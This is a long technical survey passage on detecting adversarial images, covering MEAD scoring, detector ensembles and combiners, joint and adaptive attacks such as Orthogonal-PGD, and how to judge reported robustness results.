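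In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to reuse a hidden-layer detector instead of training another from scratch. Their detector takes values from several layers of the classifier and converts each layer's values to a list of the same length. It then links the layers in a graph, with stronger links between layers whose lists are more alike. A small network uses the whole graph to decide whether the image is adversarial.

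For a new classifier, the method leaves the graph part unchanged and trains new converters for the classifier's layers, along with a small network that corrects the converters' output. This network compares that output with what the old classifier's layers give for the same image, and the method limits the size of each correction. The correction is needed because the graph part depends on certain relationships between the layers as well as on the lists having the same length.

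Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested this on three image datasets with three changes of classifier, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2. The attacks targeted the classifier and detector together. Overall, the reused detector had a higher AUROC than one trained from scratch on the same amount of data, and the advantage was especially large when the old and new classifiers came from different families.

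The method's advantage was less clear when data were very scarce, and training from scratch was sometimes just as good. This weakens the case for the method, since an owner with plenty of labelled examples can train a new detector anyway. Adaptation also requires running each image through both the old and new classifiers. Before adopting the method, an owner should check whether the finished detector still depends on the old classifier, because running two classifiers on every input could take more compute than retraining the detector once.

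## Testing against many attacks that ignore the detectors

Testing should start with a varied set of static attacks, including kinds not used to fit the ensemble's members or combiner. Anyone can run these attacks with published code, so an ensemble that fails against them isn't ready for a harder test. The adversarial images depend only on the classifier, so the owner can make them once and, until the classifier changes, reuse them to test each new version of the ensemble.

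Most detector papers test one attack at a time and report the results separately or as an average. Granese and colleagues designed MEAD because a detector can do well on average and still miss one attack almost completely.

### How MEAD counts a detection

MEAD tests a detector in four steps:

1. Choose a norm and a perturbation budget, and make several adversarial versions of each clean test image within that budget.
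2. Discard every version that fails to fool the classifier.
3. Run the detector on the remaining versions, and count the image as detected only if the detector flags all of them.
4. Count false alarms on the clean images in the usual way.

For most L∞ budgets, each image has 12 adversarial versions, made by running FGSM, BIM and PGD with each of four loss functions (cross-entropy, KL divergence, Fisher-Rao distance and Gini impurity). The minimax combiner's networks trained on the same four loss functions.

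Granese and colleagues show why the attack's loss function matters with a small two-dimensional experiment. They trained a classifier to separate two overlapping clouds of points and then attacked it. Cross-entropy attacks pushed points into the other class's region, while Gini attacks left them near the boundary. A detector trained on the cross-entropy examples was 71% accurate on those and 62% accurate on the Gini examples. A detector trained on the Gini examples was 87% accurate on those and 63% accurate on the cross-entropy examples. A detector trained on both was 66% accurate on the cross-entropy examples and 80% accurate on the Gini examples.

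Here is an invented example of the counting rule, with five images and three attacks:

| Image | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, Gini | Square Attack | MEAD result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Detected |
| 2 | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 3 | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| 4 | Caught | Caught | Didn't fool the classifier | Detected |
| 5 | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |

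The detector catches 100% of the examples from the first attack, 80% from the second and 50% from the third, an average of 77%. Under MEAD it detects two images out of five, or 40%. This is lower than its rate on the worst single attack because it missed the Gini version of an image whose Square Attack version it caught.

If the Gini miss had been on image 2, the MEAD rate would be 60%, higher than the 50% for Square Attack alone. The two rates cover different sets of images because the Square Attack test excludes image 4, where that attack failed, while MEAD includes it. To compare the rates, an owner should calculate both on the images for which every attack fooled the classifier.

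### What counts as guessing

The same rule works at every threshold, so MEAD can also produce an AUROC. An image escapes detection if the lowest score among its successful adversarial versions is below the threshold. The AUROC is therefore the chance that this lowest score is higher than the score of a random clean image.

Under MEAD, a detector that scores inputs at random can have an AUROC below 50%. If it gives every input an independent random score, a clean image with n adversarial versions has the lowest of the n + 1 scores with probability 1/(n + 1). The AUROC is then 20% with four versions and about 8% with twelve. If the detector instead gives all versions of an image the same random score, the AUROC is 50%. A detector with some ability to recognise each attack separately can therefore still have a MEAD AUROC below 50%.

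The number of attacks also affects the result for good detectors. A detector with an independent 95% chance of catching each attack's version would catch all of four versions 81% of the time and all of twelve 54% of the time, so results from groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

MEAD's rule fits an attacker who can submit every version and needs only one to pass. It is too strict for a system that blocks a sender after the first alarm, since an attacker there might never get to submit the version that works.

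### Existing detectors under MEAD

Granese and colleagues tested five detectors on CIFAR-10. Three of them, NSS, LID and KD-BU, are supervised and were trained on PGD examples with an L∞ budget of 0.031. KD-BU combines the density of training images around an input's last-layer values with the random-switching measure that Carlini and Wagner tested. The table gives average AUROCs, first for one loss function at a time and then for all four together.

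| Detector | L1 budgets: one loss | L1 budgets: all four | L∞ budgets: one loss | L∞ budgets: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 67–68% | 62.9% | 74–77% | 71.9% |
| LID | 69–89% | 50.8% | 71–82% | 53.8% |
| KD-BU | 70–74% | 50.9% | 54–68% | 36.8% |
| Feature squeezing | 74–93% | 75.4% | 58–78% | 52.7% |
| MagNet | 49–50% | 49.6% | 79–80% | 78.0% |

In the L∞ columns, even a single loss function means at least three attacks, because FGSM, BIM and PGD all use it.

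LID's AUROC fell the most. In the L1 tests, it was at least 69% with any one loss but only 51% with all four, so LID must often have missed different versions of different images. MagNet's AUROC hardly changed, and Granese and colleagues suggest that when MagNet detects the hardest version of an image, it usually detects the others too. A small drop can therefore mean that a detector is consistently good or, like MagNet under L1 budgets, consistently no better than guessing.

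Separate results for each type of attack are useful for choosing which detectors to combine. With L1 budgets, feature squeezing had an AUROC of 92.8% against cross-entropy attacks but 73.5% against Gini attacks. LID was weaker against cross-entropy attacks (69.6%) than against Gini attacks (88.9%). The two detectors might work well together, although MEAD tested only single detectors.

Averaged over all groups of attacks, NSS came first on CIFAR-10 with 71.8%, followed by feature squeezing with 66.4%. But this average gives equal weight to four groups (L1, L2, L∞ and no norm), and the last contains a single attack, which rotates and shifts the image and fooled the classifier on only 24% of images. Without it, feature squeezing would lead NSS by 67.7% to 66.3%. The order also depends on the dataset. MagNet came first on MNIST with 93.4% but scored 64.6% on CIFAR-10. An owner should therefore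 look at the separate groups before picking a member by its overall MEAD score.

### The minimax combiner under MEAD

In 2024, Granese and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their minimax combiner, which computes a compromise between its members' highest and lowest probabilities. Its members were the four small networks, all trained on PGD examples with an L∞ budget, so most of the attacks in the test were absent from their training. The researchers used 134 sets of adversarial images for each dataset, divided into 24 groups, and compared the combiner with NSS. The table shows AUROCs for some of the groups.

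| Attacks | CIFAR-10: NSS | CIFAR-10: combiner | SVHN: NSS | SVHN: combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 budget 5 | 48.5% | 62.1% | 40.2% | 76.9% |
| PGD, L1 budget 40 | 76.1% | 92.1% | 43.1% | 92.7% |
| DeepFool | 57.0% | 82.3% | 41.5% | 94.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 56.4% | 53.4% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| Twelve attacks, L∞ budget 0.031 | 83.0% | 82.3% | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| Twelve attacks, L∞ budget 0.0625 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
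| Twelve attacks and Square Attack, L∞ budget 0.125 | 9.4% | 88.9% | 32.9% | 89.2% |
| Twelve attacks, L∞ budget 0.5 | 82.5% | 94.6% | 46.7% | 92.9% |
| Rotation and shift | 88.5% | 82.7% | 91.2% | 90.2% |

The combiner had the higher AUROC in 19 of the 24 groups on CIFAR-10 and 22 on SVHN. The SVHN AUROCs for NSS may be up to nine points too low, because its ROC curve seems to stop early, as in the matched tests. Correcting this wouldn't close the largest gaps, but it could reverse the result at 0.0625, where NSS flagged 0.7% of clean images at 95% detection and the combiner flagged about 33%.

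The most striking result, 88.9% for the combiner against 9.4% for NSS, depends on one attack. When Granese and colleagues tested the attacks separately at that budget, NSS had an AUROC above 99% on 12 of the 13 attacks but 9.4% on Square Attack, the same as its score for the whole group. A plain average of its 13 results would be about 93%. The combiner had 91.2% on Square Attack alone.

An AUROC of 9.4% on a single attack means NSS usually scored the attacked images as more natural than clean ones. Square Attack adds flat squares, while PGD adds fine variation from pixel to pixel, so the two probably shift the pixel statistics in opposite directions. Training NSS on PGD examples with other budgets raised its score for the group to at most 33.8%.

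At the smallest L∞ budget, 0.031, whether the combiner or NSS ranks higher depends on how detections are counted. When the 12 attacks are tested one at a time on CIFAR-10, the combiner averages 95.2% AUROC and NSS averages 92.2%. Under MEAD, NSS is slightly ahead, at 83.0% to 82.3%. The combiner's lowest AUROC on a single attack is 89.2%, against FGSM with cross-entropy. Its MEAD score is about seven points lower still because the attacked versions it misses differ from image to image.

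The L2 Carlini-Wagner attack evaded both detectors on CIFAR-10. It is the only attack in its group, so 50% does mean guessing here. The combiner would have had to flag 92% of clean images to catch 95% of the adversarial ones. Feature squeezing had an AUROC of 86.7% on this attack in the 2022 tests, also on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It would be sensible to try adding it to this pool, after converting its score to a probability.

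### A version of AutoAttack for detectors

AutoAttack was built to test classifiers, and one successful attack on an image is enough to show that a classifier fails on it. Standard AutoAttack therefore runs its attacks in turn and stops on each image once one succeeds. MEAD requires every successful adversarial image, so Granese and colleagues changed AutoAttack to keep them all. Their version uses Square Attack, two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, and FAB, which looks for the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong.

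On CIFAR-10, the combiner's AUROC ranged from 57.1% to 78.6%. For the six L∞ budgets, it stayed between 75.7% and 78.6%, and the combiner flagged about 60% of clean images when set to detect 95% of adversarial ones.

These four attacks were much harder for the combiner to detect than the earlier twelve. At an L∞ budget of 0.25, its AUROC was 95.9% against the twelve and 76.8% against AutoAttack, and its false positive rate at 95% detection rose from 8.8% to 60.0%. AutoAttack also ignores the detectors, so the choice of static attacks can matter more than their number, and a good result against a dozen closely related attacks is weak evidence of how well a detector will handle a different one. Only the combiner was tested against AutoAttack, so the results don't show whether NSS or a plain average of the four networks would have done better.

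### How papers from 2026 test unseen attacks

Recent papers more often fit a detector on one attack and test it on others. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did this with a detector that uses a vision-language model's responses to text prompts. They trained one version on each attack and another on PGD alone. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over nine combinations of dataset and model.

| Test attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD only | Lowest of the nine, PGD only |
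|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4% | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| MI-FGSM (BIM with momentum) | 97.8% | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.1% | 94.5% | 90.4% |
| Flow (bends the image) | 99.6% | 92.8% | 90.1% |

The detector did well, with no result below 90%, but some of the four attacks are more familiar than others. MI-FGSM is closely related to PGD. Standard AutoAttack begins with a form of PGD, which usually fools an undefended model on nearly every image, so few images are left for its other attacks. On one of the three datasets, Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced AutoAttack with a simpler repeated-step attack. Carlini-Wagner and Flow are harder tests, and the detector's performance dropped more on them.

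These results can also look better or worse when compared with those of a detector that isn't trained on any attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested one that uses only the model's highest class probability. On CIFAR-10 with the ViT-B/16 model, it had an AUROC of 70.4% against Carlini-Wagner, compared with 90.4% for the detector trained on PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet with the same model, it beat the PGD-trained detector on all four unseen attacks, for example by 99.5% to 96.6% on Flow. Without this comparison, an owner could easily credit a new detector with generalising well when the attacks were simply easy to detect on that dataset.

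The experiments on SAEgis used a fixed threshold, which is closer to how an ensemble would run. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* also describes a simpler detector, which compares hidden values with the averages for clean and adversarial images. Like SAEgis, it needed several layers to detect an unfamiliar attack reliably. On one set of photographs, its single-layer version caught 87% of M-Attack images when fitted on M-Attack and 4% when fitted on SSA-CWA. Its three-layer version caught all of them in both cases.

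M-Attack and FOA-Attack, the other unfamiliar attack in these tests, activate almost the same features, so passing both is little more evidence of robustness than passing one. An owner can check for this kind of overlap when choosing test attacks and prefer those that disturb the members' measurements in different ways.

Fixed thresholds also reveal false alarms that AUROC can hide. Another test used single-layer SAEgis to detect SSA-CWA attacks on medical images, with features and a threshold taken from ordinary photographs and a target false positive rate of 2%. The detector caught 92% of the attacks, but the published precision implies that it also flagged about 41% of the clean medical images. Averaging three layers reduced the false positive rate to about 13%. A test on unseen attacks should therefore also include unfamiliar clean images.

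### Why an informed attacker needs a separate test

A static test can rule out an ensemble. If the ensemble misses Square Attack images, anyone who has the attack and can see the classifier's output scores can evade it, and the owner has a specific weakness to fix. A good result shows only that the ensemble catches these attacks, at these budgets, on this classifier.

A good result against static attacks doesn't carry over to an attacker who knows the detectors and searches for images with low scores. A static attack never uses the ensemble's score, so it finds such an image only by accident. MEAD takes the worst result from a list of images, so a longer list gives more chances of including one, but even thousands of static attacks wouldn't amount to a search for low scores.

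The NSS results show that testing against a list of attacks can be misleading. Twelve attacks at a budget of 0.125 gave AUROCs above 99%, but Square Attack, within the same budget, found images that fooled the classifier and that NSS scored as more natural than clean ones. Square Attack uses no information about NSS, whereas an attacker who knew about the detector would search for such images deliberately.

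Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their own detector on CIFAR-10 with a ViT-B/16 model. Its AUROC, averaged over PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Flow, was 99.5% when it had trained on each attack. When the attacks also took the detector into account, the average was 79.3%, lower than any of its results on unseen static attacks.

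## Testing against attacks on every detector at once

A joint attack searches for an image that fools the classifier and passes every detector in the ensemble. The owner needs this test if an attacker might obtain a copy of the whole ensemble. The ensembles researchers have tested this way did badly, and some detectors that seemed to withstand the attack had only been tested against a weak version of it.

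### What the attacker optimises

A successful joint attack has to meet three conditions. The altered image x′ must stay within the perturbation budget, the classifier must give it a wrong label, and the ensemble must pass it. Let Dⱼ(x′) be the amount by which member j's score exceeds its threshold, so that a positive value means an alarm. Under the any rule, the third condition is

max over j of Dⱼ(x′) ≤ 0

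The attacker takes the maximum over the ensemble's detectors, so only the most suspicious detector matters at any moment. If the ensemble combines its detectors another way, the attacker replaces this maximum with the combiner's score minus its threshold.

Gradient methods work best with a single quantity to reduce, so many joint attacks fold the conditions into one sum:

L(x′) + λ Σⱼ Dⱼ(x′)

Here L is low when the classifier is wrong, and the weight λ sets how much the detectors contribute to the sum. The attack searches for the image within the budget that minimizes this sum.

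Minimizing the sum of the detector values is only a substitute for the attacker's real goal, which is to pass every detector. Suppose two images fool the classifier equally well. The first has detector values of −5 and 1, for a sum of −4, and the second has −0.5 and −0.5, for a sum of −1. The first image has the lower sum, so the attack selects it, even though one detector flags it and the second image passes both. Minimizing the maximum avoids this mistake, because the maximum is 1 for the first image and −0.5 for the second. A poorly chosen objective can therefore make a vulnerable ensemble look safe, and each added detector gives the attack another way to go wrong.

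### Three ensembles from 2017

He et al. attacked three ensembles with versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. For each dataset, they drew 100 test images, kept those the classifier labelled correctly, and measured the average L2 distance the attacks needed. The attacks succeeded on every image against all three ensembles.

The first defence Warren He and colleagues tested was feature squeezing, which smooths the image and reduces its colour levels. They attacked each kind of squeezing separately before attacking the complete detector.

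| Defence | Distance on MNIST | Distance on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colour levels alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Complete detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the complete detector forced the attacker to move images 23% further than its stronger component did. On CIFAR-10, it seems to have been weaker than that component, probably because the attack on the component changed images more than necessary. An image that passes the complete detector must get nearly the same wrong answer with and without squeezing, so it will almost always fool the classifier after colour reduction too. Beating the combination therefore can't be much easier than beating colour reduction alone, so the distance of 0.945 for colour reduction alone is too high. The other distances in the table are also only upper limits on what a better attack would need.

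The attacked CIFAR-10 images had an average detector score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals. A stricter threshold would therefore have helped little, because it would also have flagged many clean images.

The second ensemble combines a general digit classifier with specialists, each trained on a subset of digits chosen according to which ones attacks tend to confuse. If an attack fools the general classifier, at least one specialist should still disagree, lowering the ensemble's overall confidence. The system treats low confidence as a sign of an attack. To test this defense, He and colleagues searched for images on which the general classifier and every relevant specialist agreed on the same wrong digit.

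The preprint and the later workshop version give very different figures for this ensemble. In the preprint, the attack needed an average distance of 2.50, reported as 81.2% more than for a single classifier. For the workshop version, He and colleagues kept only attacked images that the ensemble classified with more confidence than the average clean image. The distance rose to 3.87, but attacking a single classifier under an equally strict requirement took 3.65, so the ensemble added only 6%.

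The workshop comparison is fairer than the preprint's. The preprint's 81.2% matches the increase from 1.38 to 2.50, but 1.38 is the distance for an attack that may produce any wrong digit. The attack on the specialists had to produce a particular digit chosen at random, which is harder whatever the defence. This harder task probably accounts for much of the apparent protection.

The third ensemble is the closest to an extensible one because it combined three detectors from different research groups that weren't designed to work together. The first detector is a network that learns to tell clean images from adversarial ones. The second does the same using the classifier's hidden values, and the third measures how close the last hidden layer's values are to those of training images. The ensemble used the any rule.

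He and colleagues treated an alarm as an eleventh class, whose score is the highest whenever at least one detector flags the image. An attack that makes this enlarged classifier choose a wrong class from the original ten therefore fools the classifier and all three detectors. The average distance on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. (The paper reports this as a 60% increase, though the rounded figures give 64%.) The change was still invisible, growing from about 0.5 to 0.8 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers.

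He et al. write that fooling the ensemble took hardly more distortion than fooling its strongest detector, but they don't list the distortion for each detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the hidden-layer detector alone, the distortion rose by 34%. Their baseline was different, so the comparison is rough, but the other two detectors may have added some protection. Any gain was small in absolute terms, and He et al. suggest this is partly because examples made against one detector often fooled another.

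The preprint concludes that combining weak defences "does not significantly improve" robustness, while the workshop version concludes that it "does not automatically improve" it and adds that someone may yet find a combination that works. The milder wording fits the evidence better, since tests of three ensembles on small images can't rule out that another combination would work. But the attack succeeded on every image in both versions, so an owner who expects a combination to resist a joint attack needs evidence for that particular combination.

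### The minimax combiner under joint attack

Granese and colleagues ran a larger test on their minimax combiner, again with four small networks as members. They added the detectors to the loss functions of their multi-armed attacks, with a weight of 0.1, 1, 5 or 10. They targeted the classifier along with either one detector at a time or all four together. The table shows the combiner's AUROC on CIFAR-10 with a weight of 0.1, which did the most damage in most cases.

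| L∞ budget | Static attacks | One detector at a time | All four detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 82.3% | 45.3% | 40.2% |
| 0.0625 | 92.0% | 44.3% | 37.9% |
| 0.125, with Square Attack | 88.9% | 48.6% | 38.5% |
| 0.25 | 95.9% | Not reported | 36.5% |
| 0.5 | 94.6% | 62.1% | 36.7% |

At a budget of 0.25, catching 95% of the static attacks meant flagging 8.8% of clean images, compared with 96.4% under the joint attack.

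Under MEAD's counting rule, one evasive version of each image is enough to bring the AUROC below 50%, even if the typical attacked image doesn't look cleaner than a clean one.

The AUROC under joint attack depended heavily on the weight. At a budget of 0.25, it was 36.5% with a weight of 0.1, 47.4% with 1, 62.5% with 5 and 65.4% with 10. If Granese and colleagues had tried only the largest weight, the combiner would have seemed almost 30 points better. The smallest nonzero weight they tried was 0.1, so a smaller one might have lowered the AUROC further.

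One possible reason is that heavy weights leave too little of the budget for fooling the classifier. The test discards versions that don't fool the classifier, which leaves fewer versions of each image for the ensemble to miss. The higher AUROCs would then partly reflect failed attacks.

### Whether redundancy makes attacks expensive

Granese and colleagues reply that a successful attacker needs full access to every detector, including any the defender has recently added. They also expect redundancy to make attacks on many detectors impractical, though they leave this to future work.

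The paper's own results count against the argument about the attacker's effort, because most of the drop in AUROC didn't require fooling all four detectors in a single search. At a budget of 0.0625, attacking one detector at a time lowered the AUROC from 92.0% to 44.3%. Attacking all four together lowered it only a little further, to 37.9%.

One possible explanation is that, in the combiner's formula, a single member with a probability near zero can cancel the others. The four members also read the same class scores, so a change that fools one may affect the others. Redundancy might make attacks harder under the "any" rule, where every member has to pass the image, and with members that use different evidence.

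Computing time is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. He et al. (2017) needed at most three minutes per image. If every detector in the pool has usable gradients, adding one to the attack means running it and calculating its gradient at each step, so the attack's computing time should grow roughly in proportion to the size of the pool. The defender's computing time grows too, and the defender has to run the pool on all traffic, while the attacker runs it only on the images worth attacking.

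Granese and colleagues have better evidence that combining the networks helps. They retrained the four networks on adaptive attacks and tested them against adaptive attacks with a budget of 0.25. The combination's AUROC was 54.6%, compared with 36.2% for the best single network and 26.3% for the worst. This gain suggests that the retrained networks failed on different versions of the images.

The gain is too small to make the ensemble usable, because catching 95% of the attacks still meant flagging 73% of clean images. Granese and colleagues don't say whether they made new attacks against the retrained networks. If they reused attacks on the old ones, 54.6% is too favourable. A plain average of the four networks would have been a useful comparison here too.

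### How weak attacks flatter a detector

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains that attacks based on a weighted sum often fail because of "perturbation waste". The attack may use up its perturbation budget pushing the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right label, or fooling the classifier by a wide margin while the detector still flags the image. The best weight also differs between images and can change during a single search, so there may be no fixed weight that works throughout.

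Their attack works on whichever condition the image doesn't yet meet. Each step adjusts the image to change the classifier's label if it isn't the one the attacker wants, and otherwise to lower the detector's score. A second version also removes the part of each step that would directly help or harm the other goal. This is the Orthogonal-PGD attack that later detector papers use.

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both versions on detectors that nobody had yet broken. They used CIFAR-10 for every detector except the steganalysis detector, which they tested on ImageNet with the second version only. An attack counted as a success if the classifier chose a particular wrong class and the detector did not flag the image. The table gives the better version's success rate against each detector, with an L∞ budget of 0.01 and a 5% false positive rate.

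| Detector | Evidence it uses | Success in the inventors' tests | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Hidden values typical of decoy patterns planted in the classifier | 2% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Hidden-layer values, judged by an added network | At most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed image | At most 9% | 93% |
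| Steganalysis | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

With a budget of 0.031, 100% of attacks succeeded against all four detectors. Even when Bryniarski and colleagues set the detectors to flag half of all clean images, between 62% and 98% of attacks at that budget succeeded.

The two versions did not work equally well on every detector. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the first version succeeded 83% of the time and the second, Orthogonal-PGD, only 37%. A tester who used only Orthogonal-PGD would have thought that detector much stronger than it is. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their attack blindly to new defences.

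*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem in thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including detectors and classifiers meant to resist attack. Nearly all the inventors had run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr and colleagues found better attacks on all thirteen. Three of these defences are especially relevant to ensembles.

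One system has a detector for each class. The classifier chooses a label, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. The inventors' attack tried to raise the acceptance scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, although only one detector decides the outcome. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result. At a 5% false positive rate and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the share of CIFAR-10 images on which the system withstood attack fell from 30% to 11%. For a second version, which also uses the detectors' scores to choose the label, the share fell from 55% to 37%. These detectors, which had been trained on adversarial examples, still gave more protection than most, but less than their inventors had reported.

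The second case is a detector that checks how much adding random noise to an image changes the classifier's raw scores. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its raw scores resembled those of a clean image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten kinds. The extra checks made detection worse because the defender had to loosen each threshold to keep the total false positive rate the same. Tramèr and colleagues then altered the images so that their scores still resembled a clean image's after noise was added, and the detector caught none of them.

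This attack resembles altering an image of a truck until it produces the same hidden-layer values in the network as an image of a ship. Tramèr and colleagues found that this kind of matching worked against many detectors.

The third case combines two tests that seem to conflict. One flags an image if random noise changes its class probabilities too much, which tends to happen close to a decision boundary. The other flags an image if turning it into an adversarial example takes too many steps, which tends to happen far from a boundary. An ensemble's owner might well look for such a pair, because moving an image to pass one test should make it fail the other.

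The inventors attacked the pair with a sum of four loss terms and had little success. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler method. They made an adversarial example that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then moved it back towards the original image until it passed both tests. On CIFAR-10 this fooled the classifier on every image and was never detected, even though changes that helped an image pass one test made the other harder to pass.

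### Combiners without usable gradients

A vote or a random forest gives an attacker no useful gradient, because tiny changes to the image usually leave its output the same. The X-Ensemble and ENAD papers both describe this as some protection. It stops the simplest gradient attack, but attackers can get around it in several ways.

He and colleagues' attack on feature squeezing is an early example. Part of this detector rounds colours to fewer levels, which removes the gradient, so they used only the gradients of its other parts. They kept only images that passed the complete detector, including the rounding. The attack beat the detector on every image.

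Tramèr and colleagues attacked a more extreme case, a classifier designed to have useless gradients. Its output jumps when the image changes very slightly, so they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. This smoothed out the jumps and showed the overall direction to follow. The classifier's inventors had reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for the version trained on adversarial examples, and the new attack reduced it to 0.16%. The attack also got past the test that counts the steps to an adversarial example, because moving an image back towards the original doesn't require a gradient of the count.

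Another, more general reason not to rely on the combiner is that it receives only the members' outputs. If every member gives an attacked image the same output as some clean image that passes, the attacked image passes too, whether the combiner is a forest, a vote or any other fixed rule. An attacker can therefore target the members and ignore the combiner. Matching every output exactly may be difficult, but most combiners don't require it. Granese and colleagues' joint attack worked in much this way, since its loss included the four detectors but not the calculation that combines them.

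Direct tests of trained combiners that have no gradients, such as random forests, are harder to find. The original steganalysis detector used an ensemble of many simple classifiers to judge an image by its pixel statistics. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced that ensemble with a small neural network before attacking it. Their 99% success rate is good evidence that an attacker can disguise the pixel statistics, but only weak evidence that the attack would fool the original ensemble. A proper test of a random forest would run every attacked image through the forest itself and include at least one attack that uses only the forest's output.

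### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Florian Tramèr, who worked on the 2020 study, later proved that if a detector works against every attack within a budget ε, then a classifier exists that resists every attack within ε/2 (*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, 2021). This result helps identify reported detection rates that are too good to be true.

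The proof describes how to build the classifier. Suppose a system labels a clean image x correctly and its detector accepts x. Suppose also that for every image within ε of x, the system either rejects it or gives it the correct label. Now take an image z that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x. The new classifier works in two steps:

1. Search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts.
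2. Return the old classifier's label for that image.

The search must find an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so the image is within ε of x. The detector also accepts the image, so the image's label must be correct. The new classifier therefore labels z correctly without rejecting it.

Nobody could run this classifier, because there are far too many images to search. The result also doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so robust classification must be possible in some form. But researchers have worked on robust classifiers for years with limited success. If a detection result implies a classifier far better than any they have built, even an impractically slow one, the result is more likely due to a weak attack in the test than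 to a breakthrough.

The comparison takes simple arithmetic. The implied classifier is right on at least this share of images:

clean accuracy − false positive rate − attack success rate

The attack success rate here is the share of all images for which some attack within ε fools the classifier and evades the detector. For example, *A Few Large Shifts* reports 33.7% under Orthogonal-PGD at 8/255, with a 5% false positive rate. This implies a classifier that resists attacks on about 29% of correctly classified images at 4/255, which is a modest claim. The figure of about 93% with a classifier trained on adversarial examples would imply about 88% at the same false positive rate, a much stronger claim that needs a much more thorough attack to support it.

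### Training detectors on adaptive attacks

A defender can also try to strengthen the individual detectors. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, train a detector on attacks aimed at both it and the classifier. Their method, RADAR, repeatedly makes new adversarial examples with Orthogonal-PGD against the current detector, then trains the detector on those examples and an equal number of clean images. The classifier doesn't change, so it keeps its accuracy on clean images, apart from those the detector wrongly rejects.

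Lapid and colleagues tested six network designs, each as both a classifier and a detector. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 ImageNet classes, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Before RADAR, all the detectors had an AUROC of 100% against ordinary PGD. The table shows the range of results across the six designs against Orthogonal-PGD, before and after RADAR. An attack succeeds if it fools the classifier and evades a detector with a 5% false positive rate.

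| Dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0–61% | 95–99% | 37–97% | 0–5% |
| SVHN | 0–3% | 99–100% | 96–99% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0% | 99–100% | 97–100% | 0% |

The results were nearly the same against the other attack by Bryniarski and colleagues, which RADAR hadn't used for training. The detectors also kept AUROCs of 99% or more in most tests with classifiers they hadn't trained with.

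If these results held against every attack, they would imply a very robust classifier. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, VGG-13, had a clean accuracy of 94.2%. With a 5% false positive rate and no successful attacks at 16/255, the arithmetic above implies a classifier that would be right on about 89% of images at 8/255. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples in the usual way classified a little over 40% correctly at that budget. Later methods have improved on this, but 89% would still have been extraordinary in 2024.

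The tests also gave a more direct sign that the attack was too weak: attacks generally became more successful as Lapid and colleagues reduced the budget, with success rates of up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every image within a small budget is also within a larger one, so a good attack can't do worse with the larger budget. If an attack succeeds on 17% of images at a small budget, the true success rate against the same detector at 16/255 must be at least 17%.

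Lapid and colleagues also plot the attacker's loss during the search. Before RADAR, the loss fell to zero within a few steps. Afterwards, it levelled off at a much higher value, which they take as a sign of resilience. A robust detector would produce this plateau, but so would an attack that can no longer find a useful gradient. The training and test attacks are also closely related, so a different kind of search might do better.

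RADAR has probably made the detectors harder to fool, since attacks that had almost always worked now rarely do, though the improvement is unlikely to be as large as the table suggests. By contrast, the AUROCs of the small networks that Granese and colleagues retrained stayed between 26% and 36%. Those networks take only the classifier's raw scores as input, while RADAR's detectors are full-sized networks that take the image. The two tests also count detections differently.

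Hardened detectors fit most naturally into an ensemble that uses the any rule, because weaker members can't outvote or cancel them. Each added member still uses up some of the allowed false alarms. Training hardened detectors means making new attacks throughout, which takes so much computation that Lapid and colleagues used only 50 ImageNet classes.

### Judging a reported test

An owner who reads that an ensemble survived a joint attack can check the report on these points:

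- The attack should target the classifier, every member and the final decision, including any fixed preprocessing. Leaving a part out of the gradient calculation is fine if the tester still checks the finished images against the complete system. An attack on the classifier and one member isn't a full joint attack, though it may be all that is needed to break the ensemble.

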